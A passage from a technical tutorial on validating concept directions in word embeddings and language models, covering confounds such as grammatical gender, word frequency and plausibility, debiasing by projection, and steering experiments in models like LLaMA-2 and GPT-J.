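| queen | (3, 6) | +1.52 | +1.00 |
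| nurse | (2.5, 3) | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| engineer | (1.5, 3) | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| monarch | (2, 7) | +0.79 | 0 |

Some researchers remove the off-target concept from every word's vector instead. This gives the same scores, apart from a constant factor, because (w − (w · r) r) · v = w · (v − (v · r) r). When several off-target concepts are removed one at a time, the order can matter, because removing the second can bring back some of the first unless their directions are perpendicular. Replacing the directions beforehand with perpendicular ones that span the same space avoids this.

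### When the correction deletes real content

The correction is right in this example because the tilt was an accident of the word list. "Queen" happened to rank above "king", and better-matched pairs would have given (2, 0) without the correction.

Removing a correlated concept from the score can be wrong when the two concepts are related in meaning. In the earlier model of kindness ratings, 0.8 × goodness + 0.6 × (everything specific to kindness), a perfect kindness score correlates at 1 with the ratings. Removing goodness from the score lowers the correlation to 0.6. Whether that loss matters depends on what the score is used for.

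We can't tell from the vectors which case applies. Park and colleagues found that the direction from lower-case to capitalised words overlaps with all their language contrasts except French–Spanish. They suggest that French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises every noun. Their word pairs include "Arbeit" and "trabajo", which differ in capitalisation as well as language. A Spanish passage may therefore score as slightly German when the next word is somebody's name. Removing capitalisation from the direction would prevent this error, but it would also discard a sign of German, the capital letter on an ordinary noun. Whether to remove it depends on how many names the scored texts contain.

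The correction also requires a good direction for the off-target concept. Suppose a researcher estimates rank from "engineer" and "queen", which also differ in gender. The difference between their vectors is (1.5, 3), and projecting it out of (2, 0.5) leaves (1.4, −0.7). "Monarch" now scores −1.45, far more male than "man" at −0.11. The new error is larger than the old one and has the opposite sign.

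### Control directions in the French and Spanish test

A control direction measures a property that should not differ between the texts. Park and colleagues' male–female direction, made from 11 word pairs, served as a control and did not separate the French from the Spanish passages.

The result makes it unlikely that the passages separated on the French–Spanish direction because the French ones were mostly about men and the direction had picked up gender. If that were the reason, the passages should also have separated on the male–female direction, provided that this direction can detect gender in French and Spanish text. The 11 pairs are English, and Park and colleagues don't report a test on French or Spanish passages that differ in gender.

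The control shows that these passages had similar gender scores, but it doesn't show that gender has no effect on the French–Spanish score. To test that, one would score passages about men and passages about women, all in the same language, on the French–Spanish direction and compare the scores.

An appendix repeats the test with all 27 directions, again as histograms. English–French, French–German and German–Spanish can't serve as controls because each shares a language with the contrast being tested, French–Spanish. If every language had its own vector, all equally long and perpendicular to one another, the French–German and French–Spanish directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The method should therefore produce some separation along such directions.

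Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied many more language contrasts in *When Language Representations Interact*. They computed a direction for each of the 28 pairs among four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Fifteen of the pairs include neither French nor Spanish.

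In the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, French and Spanish passages separated strongly along the directions that involve either language. Their scores overlapped substantially along the male–female and German–English directions. But the Italian–Portuguese direction, which was made from neither French nor Spanish, also separated the passages somewhat. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to structure that related languages share.

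Shared words probably explain part of this. "Para" means "for" in both Spanish and Portuguese, while Italian uses "per". A model with one vector for the token "para" can't distinguish the two languages by that word, so "per"–"para" is as much an Italian–Spanish pair as an Italian–Portuguese one. Likewise, a Portuguese passage would probably score on the Spanish side of the French–Spanish direction. A positive score then means that a text is closer to Spanish than to French, which identifies its language only if it is known to be in one of the two.

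The passages in this study were not translations of one another, so differences in topic could also have contributed. Marinov and colleagues recommend repeating the test on texts with the same content in each language.

### Near-perpendicular directions arise by chance

Some researchers have tested for leakage between concepts by measuring the angles between their directions. If the gender and language directions are perpendicular, moving a word along one does not change its score on the other. Park and colleagues used such angles to support the causal inner product.

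Golechha and colleagues (2025) object that even random directions would pass this test. Their paper, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, appeared in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In LLaMA-2, with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

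The causal inner product strengthens the effect. Using it amounts to rescaling the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make the tokens' vectors exactly perpendicular. Take three unrelated words, say "spoon", "Tuesday" and "gravel", with perpendicular vectors p, q and r of length one, and treat them as a category with the average vector c = (p + q + r)/3. Then

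c · (p − c) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The step from the category to its member "spoon" is perpendicular to the category's vector. Park and colleagues' 2025 theory predicts the same relation for "animal" and "mammal", but this category is meaningless. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately for them.

Golechha and colleagues tested the objection with the code from the 2025 study in three ways:

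- They made up five categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects. The categories formed the same polytopes and near-perpendicular steps as the animal categories had.
- They replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and kept the real animal categories. The geometry was again similar.
- They compared words for joy with words for sadness. The vectors came out nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

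The comparison of joy and sadness is the least convincing of these. Both are emotions and occur in similar sentences, so there is little reason for their vectors to be opposed, even if the difference between them measures mood well. The made-up categories and the untrained vectors are much stronger evidence, because in those cases there was no meaning to find.

The objection removes most of the support that near-perpendicular angles give to the causal inner product, but it doesn't affect the test in which Park and colleagues left out one word pair at a time. If all token vectors were perpendicular and no word occurred in two pairs, the difference between the left-out words would have a dot product of zero with the average difference of the other pairs. Whitening random vectors therefore doesn't make the differences line up, as they did for the real pairs. The objection also doesn't affect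 the separation of French from Spanish passages, which depends on the dot products between context embeddings and unembedding vectors, not on the choice of inner product.

Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in many dimensions can make directions nearly perpendicular, and look instead at the directions that still overlap. These overlaps follow known relations between languages, which random noise would not produce.

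Some of that pattern may still be trivial, because 168 of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 contrasts have a language in common. Suppose the English–French and French–German lists each have n word pairs and share m French words. If the token vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the two directions is −m/(2n). When the lists share all their French words, the cosine is −0.5, even if the vectors are otherwise random. The informative overlaps are between contrasts with no language in common, such as French–Spanish and Italian–Portuguese. For the others, a good baseline would be the cosines computed from the same word lists with untrained vectors.

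### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, French and many other languages, every noun has a gender, including nouns for things. The Spanish word for the moon, "luna", takes the feminine article "la" and feminine adjectives, which also accompany words for women. A word embedding should therefore place "luna" closer to the word for "woman" than a comparable masculine noun would be, so a score meant to measure gender stereotypes may partly measure grammatical gender.

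Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, trained a linear classifier to tell feminine from masculine nouns in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, using 6,000 nouns in each language. They tried to exclude all nouns for people and animals so that the classifier would learn grammatical gender and not the difference between women and men. It was right more than 96% of the time in every language.

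They then removed the classifier's direction from all the word vectors, using the same formula that removes rank from the invented words. A new classifier still reached 75% accuracy on average, so they repeated the step until accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing. This took about 15 removals in all.

To measure how much grammatical gender remained, they used pairs of nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as the Italian "molecola" (feminine) and "atomo" (masculine). If the feminine nouns are closer to "mother" and "daughter" than the masculine ones are, grammar is probably the reason, because the meanings hardly differ. They also tested for two stereotypes, one linking men with science and women with the humanities, the other linking boys' names with career and girls' names with family. The table gives WEAT effect sizes before and after the removal. In the last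 two columns, positive values agree with the stereotype.

| Language | Grammatical gender | Men with science | Boys with career |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 |
| German | 1.55 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Italian | 1.79 → 0.58 | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
| Polish | 1.85 → 1.34 | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 |
| Spanish | 1.83 → 1.23 | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 |

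Before the removal, the Polish and Spanish results associated women with science, contrary to what psychologists find when they test people in those countries. This was partly because the humanities lists had more masculine nouns than the science lists, which pushed the humanities towards men whatever the stereotype. A researcher who trusted the original scores could have reported a reversed stereotype that came mostly from grammar.

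Of the corrected values for science in the table, only the German one is statistically significant, so the Italian, French and Spanish results are compatible with no association. All five career stereotypes are significant after the removal.

The word "fuerza" (strength), for example, is grammatically feminine, though people tend to think of strength as masculine. Removing grammatical gender reduced the word's association with women from an effect size of 1.0 to −0.01. Grammar had apparently produced the female score, but no masculine stereotype appeared after its removal.

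In Polish and Spanish, the removal was incomplete, although the classifier's accuracy had dropped to chance. An effect size of 1.34, close to the maximum of 2, means that most of the feminine test nouns could still be distinguished from the masculine ones by their relative closeness to "mother" and "father". This measure is nearly linear, so a direction carrying grammatical gender must have survived. The classifier's 50% accuracy shows only that one training procedure found no grammatical gender in one set of nouns, which doesn't prove that none is left.

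The opposite danger is that removing grammatical gender also removed some of the gender in words' meanings, since "la" accompanies "mujer" (woman) as well as "luna" (moon). Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan checked this with analogies such as man–woman and nephew–niece. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to three percentage points, but they combined these analogies with others about capital cities, so a gain on the capitals could mask a loss on gender. Their other checks, on how pleasant words are, show that general meaning survived but don't involve gender.

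### Word frequency

Frequency is a harder correlate to notice, because people don't think of "common" and "rare" as related to gender. But in most large English corpora, words for men are more frequent than words for women. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia text in which "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. If an embedding places frequent words near one another, it will place other frequent words nearer to "he" than to "she" for that reason alone.

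Each word's gender score was its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. Frequent words tended to score as male with both skip-gram and GloVe, and rare words tended to score as female with GloVe. These patterns could still have reflected the text of Wikipedia, if its common words really do occur in more masculine contexts.

To separate the effect of frequency from real association, they put all 1.7 billion tokens of the corpus in random order, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts. No word in such a text has any real association with men or women, so a sound measure should score them all alike. They made five shuffled versions, trained new embeddings on each, and averaged the scores. Frequent words still scored as male with both methods, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Since the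 contexts were random, only frequency can explain this effect.

For comparison, they computed the log-ratio in Ethayarajh and colleagues' formula directly from the counts, using the same female and male words. The log-ratio leaned slightly male but did not clearly depend on word frequency, in either the original or the shuffled text. The problem therefore arises when the embedding method turns counts into vectors. Counts, however, miss indirect associations, such as the one between two words that never occur together but share many neighbours.

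In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) varied the frequency of "he" in a corpus of real sentences. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. Random deletion doesn't change which words tend to occur near "he", so the log-ratios should stay about the same. They scored over 4,000 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he", which is proportional to the projection score when all vectors have length one.

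The scores changed a great deal, and each embedding method behaved differently:

- With GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever of "he" and "she" was more frequent, and rare words towards the other. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle" and "art" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler".
- With FastText, which also uses parts of words, all words moved towards the female side as "he" became rarer.
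- With skip-gram, mainly the frequent words moved.

They found similar shifts for "African" against "European" and for "rich" against "poor". In shuffled text, the similarity between words depended on their frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, so changing the settings is unlikely to solve the problem.

Centring would remove the shift that all words share in FastText, but not the one in GloVe, which differs between frequent and rare words. One could subtract each word's score in shuffled text from its score in the real text, but this may overcorrect because frequency explains more of the variation between vectors when there are no real contexts to learn from. Choosing pair words with similar frequencies avoids part of the problem, and comparing the scores with log-ratios from the counts shows how much of it remains. Both sets of experiments scored words with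 cosines, so they don't show whether dot products with unnormalised vectors have the same problem.

### Logical validity and plausibility

The correlates so far came from grammar and word counts. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied validity and plausibility, two abstract concepts that people also tend to confuse. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is implausible.

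The dataset contains 1,280 arguments of this type, each with two premises and a conclusion. Half of the conclusions are true in the real world and half are false, and each half includes both valid and invalid arguments, so validity and truth can vary separately. The table shows how often the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged validity correctly when it had to answer immediately.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
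|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The model was much more accurate when the plausible answer was also the right one. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the two accuracy gaps, 39 and 31 percentage points, into a content effect of 0.35. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the effect fell to 0.10.

They then computed a validity direction by taking the average vector before the model answered "valid" and subtracting the average before it answered "invalid". They computed a plausibility direction in the same way, after giving the model only the conclusions and asking whether each was true. In the layers where these directions strongly influenced the answers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 across the two main models and both ways of prompting.

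Two control directions had much lower cosines with the validity direction. One distinguished broader from narrower terms, using the same vocabulary as the arguments, and had a cosine of 0.10 to 0.13. The other distinguished harmless from harmful requests and had a cosine of −0.12 to −0.17. The overlap is therefore not just a result of shared words or of having two possible answers.

The way the arguments were labeled may explain part of this similarity, however. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped them by whether the model called them valid, not by whether they were valid. The model called many invalid arguments valid when their conclusions were plausible. The accuracies in the table imply that about 70% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. The difference between the group averages therefore includes about a third of the difference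 between plausible and implausible arguments. Even if the directions for validity and plausibility were perpendicular and equally long, this alone would give a cosine of about 0.33.

This also affects their finding that, across 57 combinations of model and prompt, models with a higher cosine tend to have a larger content effect. A larger content effect makes the two groups differ more in plausibility, which raises the cosine even if the model represents the two concepts separately.

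Their results for step-by-step reasoning suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. The content effect nearly disappears there, so the groups should be almost balanced, yet the cosines did not differ significantly from those for immediate answers. Both directions may also partly measure approval, since "valid" and "true" are both ways to say that something is right, and the vectors come from the token just before the answer. The controls don't test this, because calling a term "broader" is not a form of approval, but a task about whether sentences are grammatically correct would test it.

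One can avoid the leakage from unbalanced groups by using the true labels and comparing valid with invalid arguments separately at each level of plausibility. The average for invalid arguments is subtracted from the average for valid ones, once among arguments with plausible conclusions and once among those with implausible conclusions, and the two differences are averaged. If the vectors for validity and plausibility simply add up, the effect of plausibility cancels out.

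### A procedure for checking a score

A researcher with a new direction can combine these methods. They first list the likely correlates, which for a gender score would include rank, word frequency and, in many languages, grammatical gender. Four checks then rule out different explanations.

**Control directions.** One test is to score the same texts on a control direction for each correlate. If the groups differ in their scores for the concept but not for the correlate, the correlate can't explain the difference. This only works if the control direction can detect the correlate in such texts, so the direction needs its own test on texts known to differ in the correlate. The result also applies only to the collection tested, because the groups may differ in the correlate in other collections.

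A test with **crossed items** uses words or texts for all four combinations of the two concepts, such as high- and low-ranking women and men, and compares how much each concept affects the score. In the invented example, the average score of "woman" and "queen" is 2.06 higher than that of "man" and "king". The average of "king" and "queen" is 0.85 higher than that of "man" and "woman", so rank has about two-fifths of the effect of gender. With the corrected direction, the effects are 2 for gender and 0 for rank. A real test should use words that were not used to construct the direction. Crossed items give the most direct evidence on whether the score responds to a correlate, but only for correlates the researcher thought to cross. The four groups may still differ in something else, such as frequency.

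**Partial correlation.** Some concepts are too closely related for crossed items. There may be few words for things that are kind but bad, for example. If people have rated the words on both concepts, one can compute how strongly the score s goes with the concept c among words that are equal on the correlate o:

(r_sc − r_so r_co) / √((1 − r_so²)(1 − r_co²)),

where r_sc is the correlation between s and c, and so on. In the model of kindness ratings, kindness and goodness correlate at 0.8. Suppose a score measures only goodness, with some noise, and correlates at 0.9 with it. Its correlation with kindness is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which looks impressive, but its partial correlation is zero. A score that measures kindness equally well has correlations of 0.9 with kindness and 0.72 with goodness, and its partial correlation is 0.78.

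This check depends on accurate ratings of the correlate. If the goodness ratings correlate at 0.9 with true goodness, the score that measures nothing but goodness gets a partial correlation of 0.34. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence that the score measures kindness. Like removing a direction, a partial correlation also discards the part of kindness that is goodness.

**Random baselines.** This test computes many directions that should mean nothing and checks how well they separate the same texts. Directions made from random numbers are a poor baseline because word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. A better method is to keep the real pairs and swap the two words in about half of them. With 35 pairs, swapping 17 leaves only one thirty-fifth of the difference that the pairs have in common, while the vocabulary stays the same. If the real direction separates the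 texts no better than most of these, the separation is no evidence that it measures the concept. For word embeddings, training on a shuffled corpus gives a similar baseline that isolates the effect of frequency. A direction that measures a correlate would also beat a random baseline, so this test can't replace the other three.

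## Experiments that add or remove the direction

The checks so far compare scores with labels, ratings and likely correlates without changing the model's vectors. Researchers can also add the concept direction to the vectors, or remove it, and see what the model then predicts. This can test whether the direction affects the model's predictions, which comparisons cannot show. For example, a direction may separate texts about women from texts about men because of some difference that has no effect on the next word. If adding the direction makes feminine words more likely, it does affect the next word, though such an effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate scores.

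### From "king" to "queen" in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tried to turn "king" into "queen". They had ChatGPT-4 write texts that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary", and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. To each context embedding they added

α Cov(γ)⁻¹g,

where g is the direction from 11 male–female word pairs and the strength α goes from 0 to 0.4. According to their theorem, this vector changes the odds between words that differ in gender and leaves separable concepts alone. To test both parts, they followed the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

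The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and hardly changed those of "King" over "king". A vector for capital letters raised the second but hardly changed the first, and one for French against Spanish had little effect on either. Park and colleagues plot these results as arrows, without giving numbers.

The agreement with the theorem is less impressive than it looks. Adding the vector changes the log-odds of any word b over any word a by

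α (γ(b) − γ(a)) · Cov(γ)⁻¹g.

The text x does not appear in this formula, so the shift is the same for all 15 texts, and one could compute it from the vocabulary without running the model. It equals α times the causal inner product of the word difference with the gender direction. The rise of "queen" therefore shows only that the step from "king" to "queen" lines up with the gender direction, which is partly guaranteed if "king" and "queen" are among the 11 pairs. The steady odds of "King" show that the step from "king" to "King" is nearly perpendicular to that direction, as most random steps would be.

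The most likely next words depend on the text. The table gives the top four for two of the texts.

| Strength | "Long live the" | "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen | king, monarch, member, her |
| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King | king, monarch, her, member |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen, lady, woman | woman, queen, female, her |

After "Long live the", "queen" replaces "king" as intended, with a small side effect. "Queen" is more likely than "queen" before the intervention and less likely after it, although the two differ only in capitalisation and the gender vector should not change their relative odds.

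The result for the text about monarchy is less clean because "woman" ends up ranked above "queen". At a strength of 0.2, the most likely word is "her". Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the concept, but it already ranked fourth before they added anything. Since "usually a her" makes no sense, "her" is probably the first piece of "hereditary". If so, a push towards feminine words also makes "hereditary" more likely, because the pronoun and the word piece share one vector.

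The strengths are also large. Park and colleagues scale g so that g · Cov(γ)⁻¹g = 1, so adding the vector at strength α raises a text's gender score λ(x) · g by exactly α. The French and Spanish Wikipedia passages had gender scores between roughly −0.2 and 0.1, so a strength of 0.4 moves most texts out of the range of ordinary writing. The effect of such a large change is little evidence about whether a passage scoring 0.05 is more feminine than one scoring 0.

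### What remains after removal

Bolukbasi and colleagues computed their gender direction to remove it. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the part of the word's vector along the direction, so that the vector's projection became zero. They also made these words equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 words that had scored as most male and the 500 that had scored as most female before the removal, and had an algorithm sort their new vectors into two groups by closeness, without any information about gender. In another test, they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether a word had originally scored as male or female, and applied it to 4,000 others. Guessing would be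 right half the time in either test. They also ran both tests on a second embedding, GN-GloVe, whose training method concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number.

| Test | Embedding | With gender direction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Sorting into two groups | GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
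| Trained classifier | Bolukbasi and colleagues | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Trained classifier | GN-GloVe | 98.7% | 96.5% |

For GN-GloVe, the column "with gender direction" refers to an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same corpus.

The words stay together because removing one direction hardly changes how close they are to each other. If u is the gender direction, the dot product of two words w and w′ changes from w · w′ to

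w · w′ − (w · u)(w′ · u).

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length one, a dot product of 0.60 and a gender score of 0.3 each. Removing the gender direction lowers their dot product by only 0.09, to 0.51. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours originally scored as male. The correlation between this count and the word's original score fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 after the removal.

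The tests show that a vector with a projection of zero can still contain information about gender associations. They don't show that the original scores were wrong, because the labels in both tests came from those scores and the rest of each vector is largely consistent with them.

It is less clear how much of the remaining information is about gender itself. The male list included "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female list "breastfeeding" and "watercolors". An algorithm that only separated sport from other topics would do well on such words. The results for first names are better evidence, because Gonen and Goldberg did not choose the names by their projections. After the removal, WEAT still showed an association between women's names and family, and between men's names and careers, in both embeddings.

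### Gender in several dimensions

Removing several directions might work when removing one is not enough. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried this on GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. They computed the principal components of the differences between gendered words. The first component explained about 48% of the variation and the first five nearly 80%. They removed the components, one at a time or several together, and then measured direct bias, which is the average size of neutral words' projections onto the gender direction, and associative bias, which is the WEAT score.

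Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, while removing any other component alone had almost no effect on it. Associative bias did not depend strongly on any single component. It fell more slowly as more components were removed, and sometimes rose again. Removing more components also moved the words further, and the words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

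The result for direct bias is almost guaranteed. If the gender direction is the first component, removing that component sets every projection onto it to zero, whatever the words mean. The result for associative bias is more informative, and it agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that associations remain after one direction is removed. But WEAT compares whole vectors, so its score also reflects any other difference between the two lists of words. Some of the bias that seems to be spread over many dimensions may therefore have little to do with gender.

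A single projection can miss a word's indirect associations through other words. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector reflects how much more often a word occurs near "she" than near "he", and the second reflects whether it belongs to care work or to sport. The direction from "he" to "she" is (1, 0), so "caregiver", at (0, 2), scores zero, even though many readers associate it with women. Researchers who relied on this score to study stereotypes would overlook the word, but they would find it by examining its nearest neighbours.

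### Gender probes in GPT-J

Researchers can also test whether a language model uses the direction that best measures a concept. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested this for gender in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and published the results on the forum LessWrong.

The test compares two texts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". It replaces the second text's projection onto the gender direction with the first text's and leaves the rest of the second text's vector unchanged. If the direction carries all of the model's information about gender, the model's predictions for the second text should now match those for the first. Suppose the probability of "pink" is 0.10 after the first text, 0.02 after the second and 0.06 after the second with the swap. The swap has closed half the gap, so its success rate is 50%.

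Ordinary probes did almost as badly as the difference between the unembedding vectors of "she" and "he". RLACE, a method that searches for the direction whose removal leaves linear classifiers unable to separate the classes, did much better. The training sentences had the form "She took", with "her" as the next word, but the RLACE direction also worked on the sentences about colours and partly on French ones. In follow-up experiments, a difference of means did nearly as well as RLACE. The direction from "he" to "she" worked for simple sentences at the last layer, where the softmax formula applies, but not in the middle of the model.

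This is suggestive evidence from a small experiment. The training sentences followed only five patterns, and ordinary probes did better in the older model GPT-2. A direction that carries much else besides gender also gets a perfect result on the swap. Fabien later expressed less confidence in another part of the study, a direction optimised for the swap itself. That direction worked much worse on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names exchanged, while methods based on the difference of means still worked reasonably well.

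### Why the best reader can be a poor control

A probe's direction can differ from the difference of means because the probe also uses coordinates unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first coordinate of a review's vector rises with both how positive the review is and how long it is, while the second reflects only length. Positive and negative reviews are equally long on average, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each class, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

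The best linear separator is the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference of means. Here it points along (1, −0.8), subtracting length to cancel the part of the first coordinate that comes from length. The two classes are 1.67 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 1 along the difference of means. But it is a poor choice for changing a review, because adding it also changes the length coordinate.

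Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions that runs from a separator of this type to the difference of means. They used each direction both to classify texts and to steer the model, that is, to change its behaviour by adding the direction to its vectors. They compared the steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally, so that no direction could appear to steer better just because it was more disruptive.

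For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best in all three models was closer to the difference of means than the direction that classified best. The same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best distance from the difference of means is less certain. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series of directions steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for classifying and steering matched.

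The difference of means can also fail to control a model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2 2B about real places and people and about invented ones, for example "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The difference of means separated the two sets of questions perfectly, but when the researchers added it to the model's vectors, the model made up more answers instead of refusing more often.

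They also built a direction for refusing from words such as "No" and "cannot", and another for detecting invented names from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". The cosine between the two was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. This small overlap probably comes from the word lists. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", but one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the words' vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

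Such angles are weak evidence about control, as Galeone and colleagues warn. Their two directions for detecting invented names were nearly perpendicular, although both worked almost perfectly. In another experiment, they used one direction both to detect and to remove the code markers that the model puts around structured data. That direction was nearly perpendicular to one they computed from the model's activations for the same behaviour. Evidently, many different directions can be used to detect the same distinction.

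### When a push has little effect

Whether steering works also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for the effect of a small step along a direction. They measure a concept by the total probability p of words that express it, and find that

change in p ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Capacity is how much the step changes the scores of possible next words overall. Alignment is the correlation between these changes and whether a word expresses the concept. Responsiveness equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is one half and 0.03 when p is one in a thousand. If the other two factors are equal, a step has about a sixteenth as much effect at the lower p, because the softmax makes it hard to raise the probability of very unlikely words.

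They tested this with 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, compared with cases where all three factors were high. When only alignment was low, the step could make the concept's words less likely. The direction that worked best for a concept also varied from text to text. In most of the models, the best directions for two texts had a cosine below 0.2.

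The method used to find a direction also matters. Differences of means had a median capacity 26% higher than linear probes and 90% higher than random directions. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions to which the model responds strongly. These probes steered 17 to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, but detected concepts slightly less accurately (90.4% versus 93.8%). Ordinary probes therefore gain a little accuracy from parts of the vector that hardly affect the output.

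Perturbation tests in Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this. At an early layer, turning a text's vector slightly along a male-to-female or English-to-Mandarin difference of means changes the later layers far more than an equal turn along the difference between the vectors of two random texts. But the tests measure only the size of the change, so they don't show whether the change is related to gender or language.

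### Carrying a direction into another language

If a model represents a concept in the same way in every language, a direction computed in one language should work in another after a suitable rotation. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product improves this transfer, using Park and colleagues' 27 concepts in 17 models and four language pairs. They rescaled each direction by the covariance of the first language's unembedding vectors, rotated it, and then undid the rescaling with the second language's covariance. They compared the result with the direction computed in the second language.

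The rescaling beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. A fake covariance matrix, with the same variances along randomly chosen directions, beat it in 51.0%. The causal inner product therefore did not measurably help carry concepts between languages. This is only weak evidence against using it within one language. Acharya and colleagues also computed the covariance differently from Park and colleagues, separately for each language and without subtracting the mean.

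Another of their findings partly fits Park and colleagues' theory. Directions from differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly in dimensions where the vocabulary varies a lot, while directions from differences between activations lay mostly where it varies little. In the theory, the vector for changing a text is Cov(γ)⁻¹g, where g is the word direction. Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the components of g in high-variance dimensions. With variances of 4 and 1, for example, (1, 1) becomes (0.25, 1). But linear probes also lay mostly in the low-variance dimensions, which the theory doesn't predict, since a vector for reading texts should resemble g.

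### What steering can and can't tell us about a score

If steering along a direction fails, the direction may still be a good measure of the concept. Its scores have to vary with the concept, and they can do so even if the rest of the model doesn't use the direction. In the example of the reviews, the direction (1, −0.8) gives better scores than (1, 0) because it uses length, which also makes it worse for steering. A failure is evidence against the claim that the model relies on the direction, provided that the steering was strong enough and the concept could have appeared in the text.

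Successful steering doesn't show that the scores are specific either. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, where features have separate reading and writing directions, adding a feature's writing direction changes only that feature, but a text without the feature can score almost as high on this direction as a text with it. Steering a real model may not even be specific in what it changes. A vector for goodness would probably make a reply kinder, and people who rated only its kindness would conclude that the vector represents kindness. They would have to rate other qualities too, just as Park and colleagues tracked "King" as well as "queen".

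Success in these experiments also does not show that a higher score means more of the concept. Adding more of a vector usually has a larger effect, until the text becomes incoherent, but this compares versions of one text with different amounts of the vector added. A measure has to compare different texts with no vector added, and their scores may differ because of topic, length or style.

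## Re-estimating the direction from other word pairs and by other methods

Two researchers measuring the same concept may get different directions because they choose different word pairs or formulas. If a word's score changes with the direction while the word's vector stays the same, the score partly reflects the researcher's choices.

### Ten gender pairs, one at a time

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this with the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to compute their gender direction: woman–man, female–male, girl–boy, gal–guy, mother–father, daughter–son, Mary–John, she–he, her–his and herself–himself. They scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding ten times, using a different pair each time.

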